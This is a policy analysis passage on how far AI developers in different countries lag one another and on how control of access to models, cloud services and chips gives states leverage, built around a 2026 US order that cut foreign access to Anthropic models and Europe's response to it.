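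Taiwan and South Korea have no leading developer of frontier models but make parts that every leading developer needs. Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds* reports that in the first two months of 2026, Taiwan's exports grew by 62 per cent and South Korea's by 105 per cent during a boom in AI-related trade. A war over Taiwan would interrupt supplies to both the United States and China. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to a semiconductor shock as America's, so China could not use such a war to cut off America's chip supply without hurting itself.

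Russia is weaker in AI than any other major military power. It has no frontier developer and little advanced chip production, and Western sanctions restrict its imports. Its most likely routes to AGI are Chinese suppliers and open-weight models, so its access would depend on decisions made abroad.

### Who would own AGI

If the United States and China had equally good AGI, the United States could run about seven times as many copies as China with its present share of compute. This would matter for drug research, software and cyber operations, where more copies can attempt more problems at once.

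Training AGI is different because a developer has to do it only once. China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, ten times as many as Colossus had in March of that year. Some experts expect a training run of 10^29 operations before 2030. If every chip in China worked on such a run at 40 per cent of its maximum speed, a typical rate, it would take about two years. Nvidia's 2026 output alone could finish it in about two months. China would need more chips or better algorithms to keep up, but its shortage does not rule out Chinese AGI, because nobody knows how much compute AGI requires. A method that needs less compute would most help the country with fewer chips.

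Several companies could each own part of a single AGI system. OpenAI might own the model, Microsoft the chips and a foreign investor part of the data centre, while customers in Europe might account for most of its use.

Ownership also depends on when AGI arrives. Europe 2031 forecasts that in 2031 the United States will have slightly less than 70 per cent of AI compute, measured by power use, China about 15 per cent and Europe about 5 per cent. If AGI came by then, the shares would be much as they are today. If it came in 2035 or 2036, China would have had several more years to build its own chip-printing machines and memory factories. A later arrival is China's best chance of owning a large share of AGI. It would do little for the EU unless the EU built much faster than it now plans to.

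## How long a lead in AI would last

Rival developers now match the best AI models after about four to seven months, or somewhat longer on difficult tasks. If that continued, rivals would match the first AGI within a year, though its owner could still run more copies than they could. The owner's lead would last much longer if AI sped up research far more for the leader than for everyone else. Even without such a speed-up, a country that was slow to use AI could fall behind one that used a slightly worse model more widely.

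### How far behind the followers are

The best-measured gap is between closed models, which developers run on their own systems, and open-weight models. Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, so this gap is also a rough guide to the one between the United States and China. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its estimate the previous October was three months.

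These figures measure how long ago closed models reached the level that open models have now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is how long a follower will need to reach today's best level, and it can be longer.

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 with a score of 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months earlier. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. The best models have recently improved by 14 points a year. At that pace, Moonshot would need six to seven months to close the gap, and by then the best models would have improved again.

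Lags also vary by subject. The British government's AI Security Institute tested two Chinese models on cyberattacks in July 2026 for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as one released five months before it.

GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both did worse on a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and was not the best model even then. AISI has only a few such simulations and treats them as weaker evidence, but the results suggest that followers are further behind on long tasks.

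AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap narrowed, but it may not have kept narrowing. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

A single release can make the gap between Chinese and American AI look smaller than it is. In May 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But the British and American governments' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found its cyber skills significantly below those of the newest leading models.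 The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it failed the hardest levels of a test based on real flaws in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 therefore did little to disprove Amodei's estimate.

Public benchmarks may make followers look closer to the leaders than they are, because developers can prepare for the tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public with private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may come from outside companies running the open models badly during private testing. Published lags also leave out the time during which leading developers use new models internally before releasing them. The American lead over China is therefore probably six months to a year. Negele and colleagues put European developers six to 12 months behind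 the best.

### Why followers catch up

A follower can save money by copying what worked and skipping the leader's failed experiments. Knowing that an approach works helps even without a full description of the method. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. But after OpenAI showed with o1-preview in September 2024 that training a model to reason at length worked, DeepSeek released a capable open reasoning model within four months.

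Better algorithms also reduce the compute a follower needs, though not by enough to explain such short lags. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index, against GPT-5's 150. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained it with about one-eleventh of GPT-5's compute. If algorithmic progress halves the compute needed every eight months, it would have reduced the requirement by a factor of only 1.6 over that period. Moonshot must have achieved the remaining sevenfold reduction in other ways, unless the estimates are wrong. Epoch AI calls its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative.

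*Distillation*, which means training a model on another model's answers, lets a follower benefit from training that the leader paid for. Fast Company Middle East reports that someone allegedly sent Google's Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to extract its reasoning. Researchers who change employers also take their knowledge with them, including methods that their old company never published.

These routes partly make up for a large gap in spending. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet the GLM models from Zhipu, now called Z.ai, were only months behind.

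Catching up has also become more valuable commercially. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's first reasoning model, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue.

A leader could make it harder for competitors to catch up by keeping its best model to itself. They couldn't train on the model's answers, and they might not know which methods had worked. But the company would give up sales that help pay for its next data centre, and it would risk losing customers to another American developer. Secrecy therefore makes most sense for a company that expects to gain more from using AGI for its own research than from selling it, or for a government that has taken over the project.

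### How a short lead could become a long one

The argument that followers could stop catching up depends on automated AI research. Suppose the length of the tasks AI can handle, its time horizon, doubles every four months. A follower four months behind can handle tasks half as long as the leader's. Now suppose the leader's AI makes its research ten times faster for the next four months. The leader gains ten doublings and the follower gains one, so the gap grows from a factor of two to 2^10, or about 1,000. If the follower could then do tasks that take a person a working week, the leader could do tasks that take 20 working years.

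The table shows how much the result depends on the speeds. Each row starts with a four-month lag, and a speed of 1 means today's pace. The last column assumes that the follower keeps its own speed.

| Leader's speed | Follower's speed | Gap after four months | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2-fold | 4 months |
| 3 | 1 | 8-fold | 1 year |
| 6 | 1 | 64-fold | 2 years |
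| 10 | 1 | about 1,000-fold | 3 years and 4 months |
| 10 | 5 | 64-fold | about 5 months |
| 10 | 10 | 2-fold | 12 days |

The fourth row is alarming, but followers would probably speed up too. If a follower is four months behind and passes through the same stages, its research takes off four months after the leader's. The gap in capability could become enormous for a while, but it would shrink once the leader's progress slowed. The outcome would depend on what the leader could do in those four months. It could carry out cyberattacks or make many discoveries, but it would have far too little time to build chip factories or replace an army's equipment.

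However, a Chinese follower might go through the same stages more slowly. Limited compute slows everyone's research, but it would slow China's more because, with about a seventh of America's compute, China could run fewer automated researchers and fewer of the experiments they proposed.

A tenfold speed-up is also hard to achieve, because it requires that waiting for experiments take up no more than a tenth of research time today. Diminishing returns would reduce the speed-up further. More modest estimates range from threefold to sixfold, which would produce a gap of eightfold to 64-fold if followers did not accelerate at all.

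The evidence so far supports a smaller change. METR found that Anthropic was progressing about 1.9 times as fast as before. If one company kept that up for a year while its rivals stayed at the old speed, a four-month lead would grow to about 15 months. But rivals also use AI in their research, so the real increase would probably be smaller. A lead of several years would need a much larger speed-up that rivals could not copy.

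### RAND's model of a lasting lead

Being first to AGI could also lead to economic dominance without a sudden acceleration in research. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models how this might happen for the RAND Corporation. The model follows two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them: the quality of their AI (x), how widely they use it (z) and how much AI hardware they have (h). Each gap is a logarithm, so zero means the two are equal. Once the leader's initial head start has ended, the gaps change like this:

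dx/dt = ax + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = bz + ρx − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ch + μy

If a, b and c are negative, each gap shrinks on its own as the follower imitates and invests. If a is positive, better AI speeds up research enough for the technology gap to widen by itself. The other terms link the gaps. Wider use produces experience that improves AI (β), and better AI encourages wider use (ρ). The income gap y lets the leader buy more hardware (μ), while a hardware shortage limits how widely it can use AI (τ).

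With plenty of hardware and no runaway research, the lead still grows if

βρ > ab

For example, if a and b are both −0.2, each gap would halve in about three and a half years on its own. But if β and ρ are both 0.3, the lead grows anyway, because βρ (0.09) is greater than ab (0.04). Sytsma's result shows that followers could copy every advance and still fall behind if the leader learned faster from using AI.

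#### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with randomly chosen values and head starts of between three months and two years. In about half of them, the leader ended up with more than 100 times the follower's income. In about a fifth, the gap eventually closes. In the rest, it tends to grow, but so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years.

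These shares are weak evidence of how likely dominance is, because they depend on the range of values that Sytsma chose. The most important value, a, could fall anywhere from −0.3 to 0.5, so it was positive in about five-eighths of the runs. In this model the lead grows whenever a is positive, and a was positive in 96 per cent of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap. The model therefore mostly shows that runaway research would cause dominance, and leaves open whether runaway research will happen.

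The upper limit of 0.5 is partly a guess. Sytsma starts from an estimate that automation would make progress in AI software three to six times faster, then assumes that half of this progress matters for the economy and that the leader keeps a quarter of its extra speed after rivals imitate it. If the leader kept only a tenth, the limit would be about 0.2. Sytsma acknowledges that no historical evidence exists for β or ρ.

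Other assumptions favour the leader. In the model, AI can replace human workers completely, including in physical jobs, which goes further than AGI as defined here. Sytsma finds in an appendix that dominance remains possible without this assumption. The two economies don't trade goods or services, so the follower can't benefit from buying the leader's AI. The values of a, b and c stay the same for 20 years, however large the gap becomes. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, the gap would eventually stop growing, though it might be very large by then.

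Even with runaway research, the simulations that reached a 100-fold gap took about ten years on average. If AGI arrived in 2030 and the leader followed that path, it would reach such a gap only around 2040, after the decade to 2036 had ended. It could gain a much smaller but still important advantage sooner.

#### Whether a follower could stop it

Sytsma also tested two policies the follower could adopt once the leader is five times as rich. Restricting the leader's access to chips and other supplies worked better. The most forceful version prevented a 100-fold gap within the 20 years in 93 per cent of cases without runaway research, but in only 12 per cent of cases with it. Limiting where the leader can sell and use its AI prevented such a gap in 19 per cent of cases without runaway research and in less than 1 per cent with it.

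Acting earlier worked better, particularly against runaway research, but a follower would then have to act while the evidence was still unclear. It could restrict supplies only if it controlled something the leader needed, so a follower that made no important part of the AI supply chain would have to rely on speeding up its own adoption.

### Inventing AI and using it

Past technological leads have faded. The project's shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, cites Britain's early monopoly on machinery and American dominance in semiconductors. It also cautions that rivals can catch up in technology without catching up economically.

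The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that great powers rise by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as machine tools and computers, through their whole economies. He considers this more important than inventing the technologies first or dominating one new industry. In his view, a country most needs a large number of ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to many kinds of business.

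Ding supports this with evidence from three industrial revolutions. Britain pulled ahead in the first because it had many skilled mechanics who could use iron machinery in different trades, and its dominance in cotton mattered less than people usually think. In the second, Germany led the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and standardised parts across its factories. In the late twentieth century, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. But American firms adopted computers more widely, partly because American universities trained many more software engineers.

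Three cases can't prove a general rule, and the United States also had a larger population and more natural resources than Germany or Japan. But the cases show that leading in an important new industry has not been enough. They also count against the idea that a few months' lead in AGI would decide the balance of power, since the advantages Ding describes built up over decades.

The main objection is that AGI could do the adapting itself. A dairy that wanted to use computers in the 1980s had to hire someone who understood both computers and dairies. A dairy with AGI might only need to describe its problem. A country's supply of engineers would then matter less, and its access to AGI and compute more.

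This objection is fairly strong for software and office work, but weaker where adoption depends on new machinery, regulators or managers. Ding's theory would therefore probably still be useful after AGI, but laws, investment and management would matter more relative to technical skills.

#### Adoption today

In 2025 Eurostat found that about a fifth of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI, and the US Census Bureau found a similar share of American firms. However, the Census Bureau asks only about the previous two weeks and includes firms with fewer than ten employees, which tend to adopt technology later, so AI use is probably more widespread in the United States. This fits Negele and colleagues' judgement that Europe is likely somewhat behind.

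China's official internet survey counts people instead of firms. It found more than 500 million users of generative AI in mid-2025, which shows that the technology is popular but is weak evidence of its use at work. None of these surveys measures how much work AI does, so a firm that drafts an occasional email with a chatbot counts the same as one that has rebuilt its accounts department around AI agents.

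Cheap models could help followers most here. AISI calculated that a long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was the least capable of the three, so the prices aren't for equal work. But the technology chief of the software maker Mozilla told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many everyday tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. An economy that used six-month-old AI in most of its firms would probably gain more than one that used the newest AI in a few.

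### Who gains if ownership is concentrated or spread out

How long a lead lasts also affects how many countries and companies own AGI. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) explore this in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* with eight scenarios, which they tested in 26 interviews with AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former policymakers. In four of the scenarios one actor develops AGI, and in the other four development is spread among several.

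| Result | Several developers | One developer |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains | A coalition of democracies leads | "The New '90s" |
| Its rivals gain | "Cold War 2" | "Authoritarian Advantage", in which China leads |
| Both the United States and its rivals lose power | "The Wild Frontier" | "The AGI Coup" |
| Development stops | "The Corked Bottle" | "Mushroom Cloud Computing" |

The stakes are higher if AGI development is concentrated, because a single state could gain a large advantage. If there are several developers, states might govern AGI together, or non-state groups might become much more powerful and destabilise the world. The United States could gain or lose in either case. Even if American companies quickly lost their lead, the country could still gain if its allies were the ones that caught up.

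Today's lags of less than a year better fit the column with several developers. The scenario in the other column would become more likely if one company's research sped up much more than its rivals' research, or if a government took over the leading project and kept its work secret.

The scenarios cannot show how likely any of this is, because Pavel and colleagues assumed that AGI is possible and transformative, and chose extreme outcomes over probable ones. They interviewed mainly AI experts, so they may have missed political or economic obstacles that other specialists would notice. The scenarios also can't test their conclusion that the degree of centralisation is crucial to the outcome, because the team wrote one for every combination in the table.

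The eight results also don't depend on whether the European Union gains or loses. Europe could prosper under "The New '90s" if American companies sold it AGI cheaply and reliably, or lose much of its independence if they did not.

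## Whether control of access to AI gives power over other states

A state that controls access to AI has power over others only if they rely on it, cannot easily replace it and believe the state would cut them off despite the harm to itself. In June 2026 the United States showed that it could shut foreigners out of two leading models within hours. It gained little power over foreign governments, because their companies could still use older and competing models. After AGI, a similar cutoff could do far more damage, and Europe has no way to retaliate as quickly.

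### How a network becomes a weapon

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how commercial networks give some states power over others. Companies tend to gather around a few central hubs because a network is more useful when others have already joined it. SWIFT, the messaging system for payments between banks, served about 500 firms in 1977 and about 11,000 institutions by 2016. Its founders wanted a faster and safer replacement for the telex, and did not intend to create the tool of foreign policy that it became.

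A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the *panopticon effect*, and shut others out, which they call the *chokepoint effect*. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign firms that might have had no presence in America. European governments protested, but the sanctions still mattered because so much of the world's finance runs through the United States. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes the result as a bargaining advantage that comes from an actor's position in a network.

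Hosting a hub gives a state power over other states only if its laws let it give orders to the hub's owner. Farrell and Newman judged in 2019 that Washington could monitor internet traffic but had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off from the internet. But in AI, American companies own most of the compute and build most of the best models, and export-control law has turned out to let Washington exclude people from using them.

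Being able to cut a country off still doesn't mean that the country will give anything up to prevent it. The damage depends on how much work relies on foreign AI and how good the alternatives are. A simple estimate is

loss = d × (1 − s) × t

Here d is the share of a country's output that relies on foreign AI, s is the fraction of that work the best available substitute can do, and t is the length of the cut-off in years. The figures in the table are invented, although 1 per cent is, if anything, too high for today's economy.

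| | d | s | Length | Loss, as share of a year's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today, with good substitutes | 1% | 90% | 18 days | 0.005% |
| After AGI, with good substitutes | 30% | 80% | 1 year | 6% |
| After AGI, with no substitute | 30% | 0 | 1 year | 30% |

A loss of 6 per cent is about three times what the EU spends on defence, so a government would concede a lot to avoid it. The formula probably understates the harm from suddenly losing access, because a hospital that lost its scheduling system might also have to cancel operations.

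A threat to cut off access to AI is more believable when the price of AI is low, because the seller loses less if its government carries out the threat. If a buyer pays 30 for work worth 100 and has no substitute, a cut-off costs the buyer 70 and the seller at most 30. If competition lowers the price to 10, the buyer's economy benefits more from the AI, but a cut-off then costs the buyer 90 and the seller at most 10.

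### The June 2026 order

In June 2026 Anthropic launched Fable 5 as its most powerful public model. It offered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards removed, to a much smaller group. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a well-known figure claimed on 10 June to have *jailbroken* Fable 5, or defeated its safeguards.

Two days later, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

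Anthropic could not easily separate users of a shared online service by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The National Law Review (2026) calls this case the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

Anthropic complied but objected. It said the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the one demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor flaws that were already known. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It also warned that applying the same standard to every frontier developer would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic had a commercial interest in giving this account, and the government published no technical case to compare it with.

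American users got access back first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations (Euronews, *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations*, 2026), which the German broadcaster DW describes as a small group of cybersecurity firms. On 30 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew the controls after what he called an evaluation of the "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

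#### Why it gave Washington little hold over others

Companies that lost access to Fable 5 had many substitutes, because Anthropic's other models stayed online, including Claude Opus 4.8, as did its competitors' models. They could send the same work to a slightly weaker model the same evening, although they might first have had to find every piece of software that called Fable automatically.

No one had had time to become dependent on Fable 5 either, since it had been on sale for only three days. A model that had run a country's tax office for three years would have been much harder to replace.

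The cut-off also hurt the United States. Anthropic lost sales of its best product, and American firms lost access to the same tools as foreign ones. A government trying to pressure another country would be unlikely to choose a measure that hurt its own companies just as much.

Washington made no public demand of any foreign government. Anthropic made the concessions, agreeing among other things to look for and deal with security risks, DW reports. Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Relations between the government and Anthropic were already poor, as the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" in March (Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026)). The order is therefore better evidence of the government's power over American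 AI companies than of its power over other states.

#### Why a second order could be different

The order badly disrupted Americans' work because Anthropic could not tell who its users were. The partial return of access on 26 June suggested a remedy, which is to restore access to approved organisations one by one. If developers start checking their customers' identity and nationality, a future order could exclude foreigners without interrupting American users.

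Substitutes were also available in June partly because Washington did not restrict them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete on price and quality, which protects buyers from any one company, but all three must obey the same government. A European firm with contracts at all three can switch suppliers in a commercial dispute with one of them, but it could lose access to all three in a diplomatic dispute with the United States.

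The order, as Anthropic describes it, made no exception for allies either, and it covered British nationals even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch.

### Europe's response

The cut-off alarmed European governments even though they weren't its target. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026) reports that it caused "jitters" about dependence on the United States. EU leaders held their first full discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November. A preparatory note for the meeting listed foreign suppliers at every important stage: compute, advanced models, chips, cloud services and AI software, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026).

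The European Commission acted sooner, but its measures were modest. It published its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) a week after the export controls ended. Governments had been pressing for such a plan since Anthropic announced its first Mythos model in April, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy says the controls made it more urgent. The Commission complains that "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often determine who can use the best models.

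The European Commission's main response is a "Blueprint for structured access", due by the end of 2026. It will set out which European bodies should get access to models with advanced cyber skills, how to identify those bodies and what security they must have. It will also include emergency measures in case a company or foreign government withdraws access. The Commission may also try buying access jointly with member states. By 2027, it wants a European centre that can evaluate models before release, because most organisations that do this are outside the EU.

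The blueprint puts no new duties on developers, and The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* notes that it came without new legislation. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, describes it as mostly recommendations that rely on negotiated access. That criticism is fair, but it is hard to see what law would have helped, because the EU's power to regulate what companies sell in Europe does not let it force an American company to sell something the American government has told it to withhold.

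Emergency measures could still be worthwhile. A ministry that has already tested a second model and can switch to it in a day raises s and shortens t in the formula above, which makes a threat against it less effective.

Access can also be slow without any government order. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, obtained Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks with Anthropic (Boursorama's *L'UE peut enfin accéder à Mythos* (2026)). Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) puts the delay at three months. The best downloadable models trail closed ones by four to five months on short cyber tasks, so ENISA waited for most of the time it takes before anyone can download a model with similar skills. Anthropic had good reason to be careful with a model that can find ways into computer networks, but this meant a private company's judgement affected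 how soon European defenders could find their own weak points.

### Dependence on American clouds

Losing access to a cloud provider could cause much more disruption than losing access to a single model, because the fallback model often runs on the same provider's servers. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness for the European Commission found that three American companies held over 65 per cent of the European cloud market, while the largest European provider held 2 per cent. A firm that replaced Claude with a downloaded model on rented Amazon servers would still depend on a company under American jurisdiction.

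The US government can also obtain European data through these companies. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can order American providers to hand over data they control, even if it is stored in Frankfurt. AI adds to what such an order could reveal, because people type their plans, drafts and worries into it. Anthropic now keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to detect misuse. This is a sensible safety measure, but it also means an American court could order the company to hand over a month of foreign customers' requests.

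A complete shutdown of American cloud services in Europe is hard to imagine outside a war or something close to it. It would stop work at American companies' own European offices and lead customers everywhere to look for other suppliers. Cutting off one ministry, company or person would do the United States little harm, so it is a more believable threat. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him, though Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court itself.

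### Chips that carry American law with them

In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule that limits Chinese companies' remote access to American chips (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*). The rule also affects how much control other countries have over their own data centres.

The rule took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company based in China or another restricted country, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An Nvidia H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, well under 1 per cent of the 200,000 chips in xAI's Colossus.

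European data centres can still buy American chips. But if an operator won't give its supplier information about its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. Operators that want more chips therefore have a strong reason to find out who their customers are, who owns them and whether they are working for someone else, and to pass this information on to the supplier. Farrell and Newman's two effects reinforce each other here, since the threat of losing chips also pushes operators to hand over information.

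The United States has also widened its claim to jurisdiction. It used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside its export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the new rule appears to regulate that service even when the provider isn't American. A European cloud company with its own buildings and servers wouldn't depend on Amazon or Microsoft, but if it used Nvidia chips, the United States would still claim authority over whom it could serve.

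Other countries face tighter terms. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), exporting advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now generally requires a licence. Exporting them to the United Arab Emirates also requires one, unless only pre-approved organisations are involved. The Emirates' large new data centres will therefore depend on continued American approval as well as Emirati money.

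The same rule abolished a Biden-era control on exporting the trained parameters of advanced models. The United States now has fewer standing restrictions on models, but foreign users could still lose access suddenly, because the government can impose restrictions by letter, as it did with the June order.

Allies have received no promise of uninterrupted access in return. In September six American companies signed a voluntary White House accord on AI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the next steps as auditors, board committees and internal controls by the end of January 2027. None of these steps concerns foreign customers.

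### Europe's counter-levers

Ursula von der Leyen said in December that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). Europe has two obvious ways to restrict access in return, through the Dutch company ASML and through its own market. The table compares them with the American options, and the times it gives are rough judgements.

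| Lever | Holder | How soon it hurts | What the target can fall back on | Cost to the holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | United States | Hours | Other models, if they stay available | Lost sales |
| Cloud services | United States | Hours or days | Its own servers, if it has any | Lost sales and trust |
| New AI chips | United States | Months or years | Chips it already has | Low while chips are scarce |
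| Chip-printing machines | Netherlands | Months or years | Machines it already has | Lost sales, fewer chips for Europe, American retaliation |
| The EU market | European Union | Weeks or months | Other customers | Europeans lose the product |

#### ASML

TSMC needs ASML's most advanced machines to make Nvidia's AI chips. These machines print patterns on chips with extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The shorter wavelength allows finer patterns than the previous generation of machines can print with light of 193 nanometres. To produce the extreme ultraviolet light, a laser hits tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second and turns them into a plasma that emits it. Mirrors direct the light onto a patterned plate and then onto a silicon wafer.

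Only ASML sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) chip-printing machines. The Japanese firms Nikon and Canon once led the market for chip-printing machines but gave up on EUV, while ASML and its suppliers spent about two decades and billions of euros making it reliable. Air absorbs EUV light, so the machines must print chips in a vacuum. Their mirrors, made by the German company Zeiss, must be almost perfectly smooth. A rival would have to reproduce thousands of specialised parts as well as the final machine.

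ASML makes a machine that no other company can make, so judged only by the lack of substitutes, it is a stronger chokepoint than any AI model. Even so, the machine provides little leverage over the United States.

An ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source for ASML's chipmaking machines. If the Dutch government blocked sales of the machines to American chip makers, the US government could block exports of the light sources, and ASML would then be unable to build the machines for any customer.

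The United States claims legal authority over many foreign products that contain American parts or depend on American technology. It has already used its influence over ASML against China. After American lobbying, the Dutch government let an export licence for China lapse in 2019, and ASML has never delivered one of its extreme ultraviolet machines there.

The Netherlands relies on the United States for much of its defence against Russia. Each EU country also decides on its own export licences, so the Netherlands would face any retaliation first, with no guarantee that Germany or Italy would share the burden.

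Withholding new chipmaking machines would also work slowly, because chip factories would keep running on the machines they already have, and American data centres on the chips they already have. Withholding spare parts and repairs would work faster, but it would hurt TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea first, and Europe buys its own AI chips from their factories.

ASML still matters as a deterrent. Neither the United States nor Europe can make ASML's chipmaking machines alone, so the United States would also suffer serious harm if it tried to cut Europe out of the chip industry entirely. But a threat to stop the world's supply of advanced chips is too drastic to be credible in a dispute over access to one model.

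#### The single market and the AI Act

The EU can also threaten to close its market. Farrell and Newman distinguish this power, which comes from the number and wealth of a state's customers, from control of a hub. American developers could do without Europe, but would lose sales in a very large market.

The AI Act gives the Commission strong formal powers over the most capable models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, require access for its own tests, order developers to reduce risks and fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. It can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. OpenAI and Anthropic together have annualised revenue of more than $100bn, so the maximum fines on the two would total a little over $3bn. That is enough to make them answer the Commission's requests for information, but much less than they would lose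 by defying the US government.

Withdrawal would hurt more, but it would do to Europeans what Washington did in June. European firms would lose the model while their American competitors kept it. Withdrawal would also be a weak punishment while compute is scarce, because a developer could use the freed capacity to serve customers elsewhere, as Nvidia expects to sell to other buyers the chips it no longer ships to China.

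The Commission would also have legal difficulties. It received these powers to enforce safety rules, so a developer could go to court if the Commission used them to retaliate for a foreign government's decision. The EU has a separate law for such retaliation, the Anti-Coercion Instrument of 2023, which allows it to restrict trade, services and investment from a country that puts economic pressure on a member state. Using it requires broad agreement among governments that differ widely in how much they depend on the United States.

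In August 2025 Donald Trump threatened to impose tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules discriminated against American companies, and to restrict exports of American technology and chips to them. If Europe used regulation as leverage to keep its access to American technology, it could therefore lose that access.

Europe's market power works better for smaller aims. A company that wants European customers may agree to give European testers early access or to explain how it chooses who gets a restricted model, particularly if its competitors do so. The AI Act is well suited to bargaining with companies but gives Europe much less protection against the American government.

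### Downloadable Chinese models as a way out

An open-weight model is the most direct way around a cut-off, because nobody can switch off a copy that a user has already downloaded. Chinese companies publish most of the best open-weight models. A single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has enough memory to run a model the size of DeepSeek V3, so a ministry could keep a working backup on its own premises.

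If open models remain four to seven months behind the leading American ones, losing American access would leave Europe with AI only that far out of date. This would be inconvenient, but it would give Europe little reason to concede in a serious dispute. The European Commission says that open models can already strengthen Europe's cyber defences and that the gap is narrowing. Having this fallback also weakens American threats to cut off access, even if few Europeans use it.

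Substitutes for the leading models are weakest, however, in the areas where governments most need them to be good. Kimi K3, for example, comes much closer to the leading models on general benchmarks than in cyber operations. A tax office could manage with such a model more easily than an agency defending a power grid against attackers who have better ones.

#### The security objections

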